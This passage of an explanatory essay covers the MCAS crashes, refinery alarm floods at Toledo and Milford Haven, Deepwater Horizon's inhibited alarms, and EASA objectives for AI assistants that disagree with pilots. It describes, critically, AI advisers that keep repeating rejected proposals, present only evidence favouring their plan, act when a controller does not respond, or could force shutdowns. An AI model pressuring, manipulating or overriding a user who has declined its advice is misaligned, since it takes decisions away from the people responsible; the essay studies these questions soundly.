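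The NTSC concluded that the first officer lacked the training or experience to recognise that he needed to keep trimming. His training records noted earlier difficulties with aircraft handling. The report also criticised the crew's poor coordination. These criticisms are fair, but MCAS also made the crew's other work harder. The checklist for unreliable airspeed required them to compare their speed indicators once the aircraft was trimmed and stable, but the repeated activations kept the aircraft from reaching that state and interrupted the pilots' attempts to diagnose the fault.

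After the crew reported a flight control problem, air traffic control gave them eight heading changes, which added to their workload. Neither pilot had declared an emergency, so the controllers did not give the flight priority.

### What the designers had assumed

The NTSC considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes one contributing factor, which was that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. A second sensor on the other side of the aircraft was working correctly, but MCAS did not use it on that flight.

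Boeing had also misjudged how pilots would respond. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would react to a change within three seconds, and did not examine repeated false activations. The flight recorder shows the captain began to trim about 11 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the stick shaker had been vibrating for two minutes and several other alerts had appeared, so a three-second response was hardly realistic.

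A test of a single activation would have missed the main danger. The system may seem safe if a pilot recovers from one unwanted movement, but the test leaves out the effort of recovering every 15 seconds while reading checklists and talking to controllers. Repetition also makes a mistake more likely. Even if a pilot responded adequately 95% of the time, and each response were independent, the chance of 26 adequate responses in a row would be only about 26%. In reality, fatigue or a change of pilot could make failures cluster, as they did on Lion Air 610.

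The same kind of failure occurred on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the left angle-of-attack reading became wrong and the stick shaker activated ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off. The engines remained at take-off thrust, and the crew found it harder and harder to oppose MCAS, until neither the control columns nor the electric trim was enough.

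These pilots had an advantage over the Lion Air crew because the first accident had made MCAS public knowledge. But a crew that knows a system can act wrongly may still be unable to stop it in time, particularly at high speed and close to the ground.

### Breaking the cycle

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second accident, and Boeing revised MCAS before the aircraft returned to service. The Lion Air recordings suggest that three changes would have weakened or broken the cycle.

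The simplest safeguard is to compare the two sensors. They differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off roll to the end of the recording, so even a crude comparison would have exposed the fault. But the comparison would not show which sensor was wrong, so the system would have to stop acting whenever they disagreed. That would be acceptable for MCAS, since the previous crew had flown safely without it, but a poor solution for a system the aircraft cannot fly without.

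Another option is to allow only one activation per event. The system should treat the event as over only when the measured angle has returned to normal, not when the pilot responds, so that a sensor stuck at a high reading can cause only one movement. If the high reading were correct, the pilots would lose some help with a real stall, but they would still have the stick shaker.

The last change is to limit how far the system can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can always overcome it by pulling the column. This would protect a crew that had not identified the problem even if both sensors failed in the same way, a case the first two changes might not cover. It would also restore the pilot's natural way of refusing the system's action, which Boeing had removed. But a weaker system gives less help when its action is correct.

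### Limits and last-moment rescues

Other aircraft have automatic systems that restrict the pilot without a repeated struggle over the controls. Many modern airliners use flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits of angle of attack, bank and speed. Airbus generally sets firm limits. In normal operation, the computers stop the angle of attack from rising too far even if the pilot pulls the sidestick fully back. On Boeing aircraft with electronic flight controls, such as the 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing or pulling hard enough.

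A firm limit helps a startled pilot who has to climb quickly, because the pilot needn't judge how hard to pull, but it leaves the pilot with less control if the computer is wrong about the limit. Boeing's approach gives a determined pilot the final say, but an overloaded pilot may push through the resistance without realising what it means. Both approaches depend on good data, and the pilots of Air France 447 lost the protection of a firm limit because of bad data.

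The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes control only when a crash is imminent, then rolls the aircraft level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre. The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

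The late timing matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. A system that intervened early would keep interrupting them, and they would probably want to switch it off. By the last possible moment, a conscious pilot who knew the ground was close would normally have pulled up, so not pulling up is strong evidence that the pilot has missed the danger. Acting on a lack of response is therefore much safer at that point than earlier in the flight.

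A mistaken intervention also usually does little harm. An error in the terrain map could cause an unnecessary climb, but the pilot would have control again within seconds. The faulty sensor on Lion Air 610, by contrast, made MCAS push the aircraft towards the ground, and overriding it once did not stop it from activating again.

A diversion assistant could use the F-16 system's timing without taking control. It could calculate the last point at which the aircraft would still have enough fuel to reach the alternative airport, and wait until shortly before then to prompt the captain again. She would still have time to use what she had learned since refusing, and the second prompt would include the new information that she was about to lose the option.

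## Repeated alarms in industrial control rooms

When something goes wrong in a refinery, one operator may receive dozens of alarms in ten minutes, many of them repeats. Process plants therefore have detailed rules for handling an alarm after it first sounds. Many plants follow ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, or its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Most of these alarms sound when a measurement crosses a fixed limit and involve no AI.

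### The life of one alarm

A storage tank might have a high-level alarm set at 80%. When the level passes 80%, the alarm becomes active, a horn sounds and a line flashes on the operator's screen. The operator acknowledges the alarm, which stops the horn and the flashing, but the line stays on the screen because the tank is still too full. Once the operator has reduced the inflow and the level has fallen, the alarm returns to normal and the line disappears.

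The tank's level may also fall before the operator acknowledges the alarm. The documentation of PyAutomation, a software package for industrial automation, describes a separate state for this case. The alarm stays on display as returned to normal but unacknowledged, so that an operator who was busy for a minute can still learn that the tank came close to overflowing and that the problem has cleared. If the level rises again, the alarm becomes active again.

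Some alarms should not clear by themselves. OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, part of a specification for exchanging data between industrial systems, describes a latched alarm, which stays active until someone resets it, even if the measurement has returned to normal. This suits conditions that call for a physical inspection. The FAA's rule for cockpit alerts instead requires an alert to disappear when the condition ends. However, a plant can send someone to inspect the equipment, which is usually impossible on an aircraft in flight.

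Re-alarming means announcing an alarm again after a set time if it is still active, even though the operator has acknowledged it. This can help an operator who acknowledged the alarm and then forgot about it. Otherwise the repeat adds no new information, unlike a second alarm when a tank reaches 90% full, often called a high-high alarm, which signals that the level has risen.

### Taking an alarm off the screen

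Operators and engineers can also keep an active alarm from distracting anyone. The main methods differ in who uses them and in how the alarm comes back.

| Method | Who or what applies it | How the alarm returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator | Usually automatically, after a set time | A known alarm that keeps sounding |
| Suppression by design | The system, under rules that engineers wrote in advance | When the rule no longer applies | A low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off |
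| Removal from service | Plant staff | When someone puts it back | A broken sensor that awaits repair |

The OPC Foundation points out that the system continues to process the alarm in all three cases, but does not process a disabled alarm at all. An operator can therefore still check whether a shelved alarm is active.

Shelving is the closest of the three to a refusal. The time limit matters because the operator's reason for shelving the alarm may not last. The refinery at Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed two people in 2022, let operators shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours and others for less, and did not let them shelve the rest at all, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). An operator who shelves an alarm for 12 hours may go home before it returns, so the next shift needs a list of shelved alarms.

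Suppression by design spares the operator from deciding whether to suppress an alarm during an emergency, but it works only in situations the engineers foresaw. Removing an alarm from service carries a different risk, because no timer turns it back on. It therefore makes sense for a plant to require a record of the removal and approval from someone other than the operator bothered by the alarm.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

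Control-room guidance generally defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes. At that rate, an operator has less than a minute to read each alarm, find its cause and act. The ASM Consortium, an industry group concerned with abnormal situations in plants, considers 10 alarms in ten minutes about the most that people can analyse and react to.

In its Publication 191, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) assesses alarm rates after a major upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with". It considers more than 100 "definitely excessive" and expects that operators will stop using the alarm system.

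Re-alarming can bring an operator close to a flood even when nothing is happening. Suppose an operator normally receives one new alarm every ten minutes. This is a realistic figure, since one console at the Toledo refinery averaged between about 5 and 8 alarms an hour in the first three months of 2022. Suppose there are also twelve standing alarms, which stay active for long periods. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a white paper from a supplier of control systems, attributes alarms that last more than a day to causes such as broken equipment and alarm limits that do not suit the plant's current operating state. If each of the twelve sounds again every 15 minutes, together they add

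12 × 10 / 15 = 8 alarms every ten minutes.

The operator now receives nine alarms in ten minutes instead of one, and eight of them contain no new information. Over a 12-hour shift, the operator receives 576 repeats and 72 new alarms. Two more standing alarms would raise the average to 10.3 in ten minutes, which would be an alarm flood even though the plant had not changed.

This calculation assumes the repeats are evenly spread. If all twelve alarms began in the same upset and their timers started together, the repeats would arrive in a burst every quarter of an hour. Each burst alone would be a flood, and an operator could easily miss a new alarm that arrived during it.

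### Milford Haven and Toledo

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, lists too many alarms among the failings, which made the operators' response less effective. The operators' screens also lacked a good overview of the process, and the control system showed a shut valve as open. The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think, but would not have corrected the false valve reading.

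The Toledo accident shows in much more detail how an alarm flood develops. On 20 September 2022, a series of upsets began at the refinery in the early morning. That evening, naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed from one part of the plant into the Fuel Gas Mix Drum, a vessel meant for gas. More than 23,000 pounds (over 10 tonnes) of naphtha escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited at 6:46 p.m. Two employees, who were brothers, died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put the property damage at about $597 million.

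By then the operators had been in an alarm flood for nearly 12 hours. Their console recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., or about one every 12 seconds. During the night shift, which began at about 4:50 p.m., the console received between 24 and 281 alarms in each ten-minute period.

Giving an alarm high priority helps only if the operator has time to look at the alarm list. At one refinery, an alarm for a high level in a drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. The system gave it high priority and a matching colour, and the refinery relied on the operators' response to it as a safeguard. An operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17 p.m., just after a high-high alarm had sounded for the same drum. The console had received 55 alarms in those few minutes, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that dealing with them had probably delayed the call.

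The most frequent alarm in the last hour and a quarter reported a high flow into the drum from the coker gas plant, the source of the naphtha. At 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. The investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve that let naphtha into the gas plant stayed open until 7:04 p.m., nearly 20 minutes after the fire began. The alarm was correct, but the operators may have been too overwhelmed to work out why it kept sounding.

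One of them had also shelved two high-level alarms for a tower in the gas plant as it filled with naphtha. This was an ordinary use of shelving during an alarm flood, but it removed from the list of active alarms a sign that liquid was building up on its way to the drum.

The alarm flood was only one of the causes. Naphtha had overfilled the same drum during an upset in 2019, but the refinery had not installed equipment to prevent a repeat or effectively told the board operators about it. Even without the alarm flood, an operator might therefore have taken some time to work out where the liquid came from. The investigators also argued that shutting down the unit, or circulating its contents without processing more oil, would probably have let the staff cope with the alarms and find the open valve. Instead, as at Milford Haven, the staff tried to manage the upset with the plant running.

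### Why the monthly figures looked acceptable

ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system be in flood for less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. Over 30 days, that is about 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator faced a seven-hour flood in a single shift.

An average alarm rate can reveal little about the worst periods, as Toledo's figures show. Most months of 2022 met the ISA targets. The console was in flood for 0.18% of the time in January and 0.30% in February, but 13% in July, when the refinery was starting up after a planned shutdown. It averaged 9.5 alarms an hour on the day before the fire and 254.5 on the day of the fire.

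The investigators recommended that ISA add targets for single floods, such as their duration and peak rate. They also asked the refinery's owner, Ohio Refining Company, to adopt EEMUA's figures for upsets. According to a later summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company did so and now reviews floods daily as well as monthly. Daily reviews make individual bad days visible in the records, but that alone doesn't make later floods easier to handle.

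### Removing the repeats

Some alarms repeat because the measurement hovers around the limit. If the level in the example tank wavers between 79% and 81%, the alarm can start and clear many times a minute. A deadband prevents this by keeping the alarm active until the measurement has moved back past the limit by a set margin. With a deadband of five percentage points, the tank alarm would sound at 80% and clear only when the level fell below 75%. An on-delay has a similar effect by holding back the alarm until a high reading has lasted for a set time, and an off-delay keeps the alarm active for a set time after the reading drops back below the limit.

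The investigators concluded that Toledo could have made the flood more manageable with these methods. By their count, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. As a rough estimate, if each source had sounded only once, the total would have fallen by 73%, to 203. That is still 27 alarms every ten minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold and within the range EEMUA calls "hard to cope with".

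The estimate is optimistic, because some repeats signalled a real change and a good system would have kept them. Repetition therefore accounted for most of the noise at Toledo, but the operators would still have faced an alarm flood without it. According to Alford (2019) in *Applying Alarm Management*, basic improvements leave some floods in place partly because one event in the process can set off many different alarms at about the same time. When a compressor stops, for example, the pressure, flow and temperature alarms around it may all sound.

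More advanced methods treat related alarms together. The system can replace a group of alarms with a single one, or suppress those that are irrelevant while a unit is shut down. The refinery's new alarm policy allows alarms to be hidden after a major event if they are meaningless to the operator at that moment and hiding them cannot itself create a hazard. Engineers can judge in advance which alarms will be meaningless when a compressor stops, but they cannot do this for every combination of faults.

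### Deepwater Horizon: silencing the general alarm

Plant staff who get too many false alarms may do more than ignore them. On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and the rig sank two days later.

The chief electronics technician of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig told investigators that the crew routinely put some gas detectors in "inhibited" mode. In this mode, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), a detection would appear on the control panel but no alarm would sound, so that false alarms did not wake people. Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on gulf rig disabled before oil spill* reports his testimony that the general alarm, which warns everyone on board, was inhibited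 for the same reason. In the emergency it did not sound automatically, and workers had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers. Transocean, which owned the rig, denied that convenience was the reason.

Accounts differ on what inhibiting an alarm did. *Critical Alarms*, an article on the maritime news site gCaptain, argues that the alarm still sounded for the officers on the bridge and that only the automatic steps after it, such as waking the crew, waited for a person. On that reading, a trained person checked each alarm before disturbing everyone else, much like an ordinary division of work. The Coast Guard found that the bridge received several gas alarms that night, which at least partly fits this account.

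When a person has to trigger the response to an alarm, that person needs to know what to do. The bridge crew had no training or procedures on when to order an emergency engine shutdown in response to gas alarms, and nobody ordered one. The U.S. Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

The rig floated above the well and used its engines to hold its position, so automating that step carried a serious risk. The US National Academies explain that 13 of the rig's 27 gas detectors triggered automatic responses, such as cutting power to the affected area. For the detectors in the engine-room ventilation, a crew member had to confirm the alarm first, because stopping an engine on a false alarm could have let the rig drift.

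Better detection could have reduced both the crew's problem with false alarms and the danger of losing the engines. According to BP's account, the system was designed with only one gas detector at each location, so it could not check a doubtful reading against a second detector. With several detectors at each location, designers can require two to agree before the siren sounds or the engines stop.

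The effect is easy to calculate for a common arrangement, in which any two of three detectors must agree. Suppose each detector notices gas 95% of the time and gives a false reading in 1% of checks. If their errors are independent, then

P(detection) = 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3%

P(false alarm) = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

Together, the three detectors miss gas less often than one alone and give about one thirtieth as many false alarms. The benefit is smaller if the same dirt or damp affects all three. Even so, using three detectors would address the crew's reason for silencing the alarm without reducing their protection.

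### Why shutdown systems are separate from alarms

An alarm gives the operator time to act before something bad happens. A trip acts without the operator when a measurement passes a more extreme limit, for instance by closing a valve or stopping an engine. In the example tank, the alarms might sound at 80% and 90% and a trip might close the inlet at 95%. Engineers normally give the trip its own sensor, logic and valve.

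This separation prevents one fault from disabling both. Suppose the operator fails to deal with one high level in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 1,000. Now suppose the alarm and the trip share a level sensor that is stuck in one case out of 50. A stuck sensor defeats both protections, so the tank overflows at least 20 times as often.

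Separating the trip from the alarms also makes it safer to let operators silence alarms. If the trip works independently, an operator who shelves the wrong alarm loses a warning, but the trip remains as the last safeguard. At Toledo, the operators' response to the drum alarm was a safeguard against overfilling, so anything that distracted them from it weakened the plant's protection.

Deepwater Horizon's engines had three safeguards against running too fast. An electronic system acted at 13% above normal speed, the engine's governor at 15%, and a mechanical trip at 18%. The mechanical trip worked independently of the other two. Crew members still heard the engines speed up before the explosions, and investigators could not determine why none of the safeguards stopped the engines, because the engines had sunk with the rig.

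The engines may have been drawing in flammable gas with their air. The first layer cut off both fuel and air, but the other two mainly cut off the fuel, which might not stop an engine already burning gas from the well. If so, the layers were independent but still had the same weakness. Separate equipment protects against a shared fault, but designers also have to consider whether a single event could defeat every layer.

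A trip can stop production, and on a floating rig it could cause the drift that the designers feared. Like a copilot's duty to take over, a trip works best when its trigger is fixed in advance and a mistaken response does little harm. Bringing a refinery through a day of upsets is a different kind of problem, for which operators need advice they can question.

### What AI might add

AI could help in a control room by sorting alarms during an alarm flood or by recommending what to do. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) mentions adaptive and predictive alarms among the advanced methods that its guidance covers. An adaptive alarm changes its limit to suit the conditions, and a predictive alarm sounds before a measurement reaches the limit. Neither has to use AI. If a tank is 70% full and its level is rising by two percentage points a minute, arithmetic is enough to predict that it will reach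 90% in ten minutes. Machine learning would be more useful where the prediction depends on many measurements.

A filter is most attractive in a flood, when its mistakes are also hardest to notice. Suppose that 100 alarms arrive in ten minutes and five of them need action. An AI filter shows the operator each important alarm with a probability of 98% and hides all but five of the rest. The operator now sees about ten alarms instead of 100. But if the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it has hidden at least one important alarm is

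1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

That could still be a great improvement, because an operator with 100 alarms may well miss more. A fair test would therefore compare how many important alarms operators miss with and without the filter, not just report how many alarms it removes.

The flow alarm at Toledo would make a good test case for alarm filters. A filter that had learned to treat frequent alarms as a nuisance might have hidden this one, which pointed to the source of the naphtha. A simpler display that showed the alarm once, with a count of how often it had sounded, would have cut the repetition without hiding the alarm.

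An AI adviser would also raise the question of what to do when the operator disagrees. The investigations into Milford Haven, Deepwater Horizon and Toledo concerned conventional alarms, so they don't show what happens after an operator rejects an AI's recommendation. If an AI at Toledo had recommended closing the naphtha valve and received no answer, the operators probably would not have been refusing.

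Alarm shelving offers a tested pattern for handling an operator's refusal of an AI recommendation. The operator could shelve the recommendation for a set time, while it stayed on a list visible to the next shift. It could return sooner if a measurement passed a limit the operator had chosen, and the display would then show which limit was passed.

The AI adviser should also not be able to respond to rejected advice by triggering a shutdown. If it could, the operator could no longer treat the advice as optional.

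## What aviation regulators ask of an AI that disagrees with its user

Most control-room alarms report a condition and leave the response to the operator, but an AI assistant in a cockpit may recommend a different plan from the crew's. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed such disagreements in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which lists numbered design objectives for AI systems that assist pilots and air traffic controllers. The objectives on human factors are labelled HF, and most include an early indication of how a manufacturer could show compliance. The objectives are guidance, not law. The FAA also has a roadmap for AI safety, but according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* it has so far focused less on human factors.

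### How much authority the AI has

EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide work and authority with people. The last column applies its levels to the diversion assistant.

| Level | Role of the AI | The diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports a person's perception or analysis | Highlights the fog at the destination |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Recommends another airport |
| 2A | Carries out tasks towards the user's goal | Enters the route the captain has chosen |
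| 2B | Works towards a shared goal, negotiates and takes initiative | Argues for another airport and revises the plan with her |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can intervene | Diverts unless someone intervenes |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can intervene | Diverts |

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, also describes a Level 0 for AI that processes information in the background without direct contact with a user.

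The step from 2A to 2B matters most in a disagreement. According to the EASA definitions quoted in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, a 2A system follows a fixed division of tasks and need not share the user's understanding of the situation. A 2B system and its user share that understanding and can change their strategy together in real time, so communication is essential. When the captain says no, a 2A assistant can stop, but a 2B assistant still has the shared goal of a safe landing, so its designers have to decide what it does next.

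### Arguing for a better plan

Under HF-05, the system should be able to identify a suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one in complex situations during normal operations. EASA's reason is that people under stress or a high workload can fixate on one solution, as the Garuda captain apparently did on his approach to Yogyakarta. To comply, the system would monitor the situation, predict the results of the user's actions, and propose one or more alternatives if its own solution differs from the user's. It would compare the results on measures such as time, workload and distance flown, and make its reasons available. The user could then accept or reject the proposal.

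A corollary requires that the system can "process and act upon a proposal rejection from the end user". A system that can only register consent would fail this requirement. But "act upon" could mean dropping the subject, planning around the user's choice or looking for a third option. The guidance on HF-05 goes no further than the user's opportunity to accept or reject.

The condition for making a proposal is also loose. An optimising program will nearly always find a plan slightly better than the person's, perhaps one that saves a minute. If it proposed every such plan, many of the proposals would be nuisance alerts. Designers could use Horvitz's threshold to decide which differences are worth raising.

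HF-06 covers complex situations in abnormal operations, such as extreme weather, unforeseen airspace closures and system failures. The system should diagnose the problem, propose a way to resolve it and explain the likely consequences. It should also be able to "process and act upon arguments shared by the end user". This requires more of the system than HF-05 does, because an argument can contain information that the system lacks. If the captain reports that the fog is lifting, the assistant should check whether this changes its recommendation.

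Most of EASA's guidance on HF-06 covers failures of the AI system. The system should be able to detect whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output or is relying on unreliable information. This could settle some disagreements quickly, because an assistant that detects an outdated weather feed can withdraw its advice instead of defending it. The guidance doesn't cover how the system should weigh a user's argument against its own data. A controller's remark about the fog might be more recent than the assistant's weather report, or just more optimistic, so the assistant would at least need to know the time and source of each observation.

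Under HF-07, the system should detect poor decisions in time-critical situations, alert the user and offer help. It might recognise such a situation from the phase of flight, how often the user interacts with it, or stress in the user's voice. EASA judges whether a decision is poor only by the information the person had and the goals they had to balance, which is a fair standard. It also points out that a single decision need not be perfect, because people can usually correct it with later ones.

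That standard is difficult for a machine to apply. The captain may have heard something on the radio that the assistant has no record of, and a strained voice may mean only that she is busy. The objective is more useful on timing, because it requires the system to leave the user enough time to act. An alert as late as the Garuda copilot's call for a go-around would hardly meet that requirement.

Under HF-08, the system should propose alternatives and support its positions, choosing what information to present and whether to use speech or a display. The person and the AI may work towards an agreement from the start, or they may each prepare a solution and then compare the two. The second approach probably protects the captain's judgement better, because she forms a view before seeing the AI's.

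A system that chooses its own supporting information could present only the facts that favour its plan. EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides, calls for Level 2 systems to pose "no risk" of manipulating the user's behaviour. This is a very strict standard for a system that is also supposed to argue, because AI arguments led many people to abandon correct answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. One safeguard would be to make the assistant display the best evidence against its recommendation, such as the controller's report, next to the evidence for it.

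### Misunderstanding and rejection

Further objectives apply when the user and the system communicate in ordinary speech. Under HF-10, the system should show that it has recognised the user's intention. Under HF-11 and HF-12, it should monitor what the user says and does to notice when they may have misunderstood or misinterpreted something.

Under HF-13, a system that has confirmed a misunderstanding should then resolve it. EASA suggests that the system could repeat the message with emphasis on the misunderstood part, ask for clarification, add context or explain why it sent the message. It could also speak louder or add a visual or touch cue. EASA sets no order for these steps, so a system could speak louder before it explains itself, though explaining first would probably be better.

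HF-05 has no such list for a rejected proposal, so the guidance sensibly links repetition and extra volume to misunderstanding, not disagreement.

A system may still mistake a refusal for a misunderstanding. HF-11 treats an inappropriate response as a possible sign of misunderstanding, and a system that has calculated a different answer may classify a refusal as inappropriate. If the captain keeps flying towards the foggy airport, a badly designed assistant could treat this as a sign that she has not understood and repeat itself more loudly.

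HF-13 offers some protection, because it applies only to a confirmed misunderstanding. EASA also suggests asking about the user's intention when a response seems wrong. The assistant could ask the captain whether she means to continue despite the forecast, and treat a "yes" as a refusal. Answering one such question takes little effort, but a question after every refusal would make refusing more work, as the nearly hard stop did for clinicians.

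Under HF-14, the system should not interrupt other conversations and should stop talking when the user asks it to. EASA makes an exception when nobody is addressing a priority message or an emergency, and the system may then interrupt less important talk. These rules cover when the system may speak, so they do not settle what happens to a rejected proposal. If a captain asks for quiet while she talks to a controller, she has postponed the discussion, and the assistant may raise its proposed diversion afterwards if she has not yet answered.

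Under HF-21, users should be able to switch off speech and use another channel, such as a screen. EASA does not accept muting alone as a solution for a poorly performing speech system, because the information must still reach the user and attract attention. For the diversion assistant, this suggests that turning off the voice would move the recommendation to the display without withdrawing it. The captain would need a separate way to decline it.

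### The declined diversion under these objectives

Suppose the assistant has proposed the diversion, compared the fuel and arrival times, and given its reasons, in line with HF-05 and HF-08. The captain declines because a controller has told her the fog is lifting. The assistant acknowledges her decision. If the fog counts as an abnormal situation, the assistant also takes the controller's report into account under HF-06.

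Two minutes later, the assistant's solution still differs from the captain's, so the condition that led to the first proposal still holds. Software that applied this condition literally would propose the diversion again at every recalculation. If it recalculated every two minutes, she would hear the same proposal 20 times in 40 minutes. The corollary on rejection prevents this only if the designers take "act upon" to include keeping a record of the refusal, which MCAS did not do with the pilots' corrections.

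After the captain rejects its suggestion, a better assistant would start to work on her plan. For example, it could track how much fuel she will have on arrival, which would also help it notice if her plan stopped being safe.

Now suppose a new weather report shows that visibility at the destination has fallen below the minimum for landing. A second proposal is justified because the captain did not have this evidence when she refused. The assistant should begin with what has changed, so that she does not mistake the message for a repeat. If little time remains, HF-07 supports an alert as well.

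HF-14 still affects how the assistant delivers the message. If the crew are already discussing the new report with the controller, the assistant should wait or use the display, because someone is addressing the problem. If the crew have not noticed it, the assistant may interrupt. If the report had confirmed that the fog was lifting, the assistant should have withdrawn its recommendation.

Many updates less clearly justify asking again. Fuel falls throughout a flight, so an assistant that treated every lower reading as new evidence would always have a reason to ask again. A better test is whether the aircraft has less fuel than the captain expected when she made her decision, or whether she is about to lose an option.

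### What the objectives leave to designers

Objectives HF-05 to HF-14 set no limit on how often a system may return to a rejected proposal. They also leave open how much the facts must change first and how long a refusal lasts. The two-challenge rule sets a number of challenges for copilots, and control room operators can shelve an alarm for a set time, but these objectives contain no equivalent. They also don't settle whether an assistant may report the disagreement to the airline's operations centre, which could put the captain under pressure from her employer during a flight.

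There is a case for this flexibility, because the objectives cover both cockpits and air traffic control. A controller may want a revised landing sequence within seconds, while a captain's choice of destination might reasonably stand for half an hour, so no single limit would suit both. But manufacturers should have to justify their own limits with tests, including tests in which the AI is wrong. Otherwise, an assistant that nags could still meet HF-05.

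The exception for emergencies needs similar care. If the assistant alone judges that there is an emergency nobody is addressing, the error behind a bad recommendation could also lead it to talk over the captain. As with a copilot's duty to take over, it would be safer to set the trigger in advance, for example as a minimum quantity of fuel.

### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. According to EASA, the notice sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements include human oversight. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists human factors among the notice's areas of focus. The notice applies to Levels 1 and 2. EASA plans a second notice in 2026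 to extend the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

On 3 June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue covers more AI techniques and adds Level 3, where the human user may be in another place or not present at all (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the user can override a Level 2 system at any moment, while at Level 3A a person watches from a distance and steps in when the system sends an alert. If a person learns of a decision only when the AI sends an alert, the AI's alerting rules also determine when anyone can object.

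The announcements of the two drafts do not indicate whether EASA has kept, changed or dropped HF-05 to HF-14, so the contrast between misunderstanding and rejection is best treated as the agency's position in 2024, not a settled rule. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference still describes both drafts as proposals and gives only general principles. EASA includes alerting, override and recovery in the human role and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the diversion assistant, that would mean testing whether a busy captain can decline a proposal and still keep track of the flight.

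Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might warn crews of a possible runway overrun, with traffic detection to follow. These systems may not argue with pilots, and existing rules for alerts already cover much of what they would do.

### How three prototypes handle refusal

HAIKU, a European research project, has built prototypes that give people different ways to decline help. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes three of them, including COMBI, the real counterpart of the diversion assistant. When a crew can reach neither the destination nor the planned alternate, they may need 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport. COMBI identifies up to three in less than a minute, and the crew can question its selection before they choose. They could use some of the time saved to check its answer. In this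 scenario the crew already have to divert, so they can disagree with COMBI about where to land but not about whether to continue to the destination.

FOCUS helps a single pilot recover from a startling event such as a lightning strike. It detects startle from signs such as breathing and heart rate, follows the pilot's gaze, and highlights the right instrument only if the pilot is looking elsewhere. This avoids the redundant instructions that did so much harm in Parasuraman and Miller's experiment with the impatient aid. In two simulations of a lightning strike, FOCUS helped airline pilots regain control quickly, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Pilots can cancel it once they feel in control again. This respects their authority, though a startled person may not be the best judge of when they have recovered.

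The tower assistant, ISA, suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. If an aircraft approaches faster than expected, ISA changes the sequence and explains the change on request. If the controller does nothing, ISA puts the change into effect after a short time. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places ISA at Level 2A, which it describes elsewhere as an agent that completes tasks when the operator demands them. A controller's failure to respond is a weak form of demand, especially during an emergency. ISA could reduce the problem by waiting for explicit approval whenever the controller's workload is high.

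The project also produced 165 design requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness, and applied them to the three prototypes. To help a captain judge advice she is inclined to reject, the review behind the requirements recommends that the display show the alternatives the AI discarded, the data it ignored, and how confident it is given the data it learned from. It also recommends a view of the aircraft's safety that the AI has not filtered. This may be the most valuable feature, because an AI's explanation can contain the same error as its advice.

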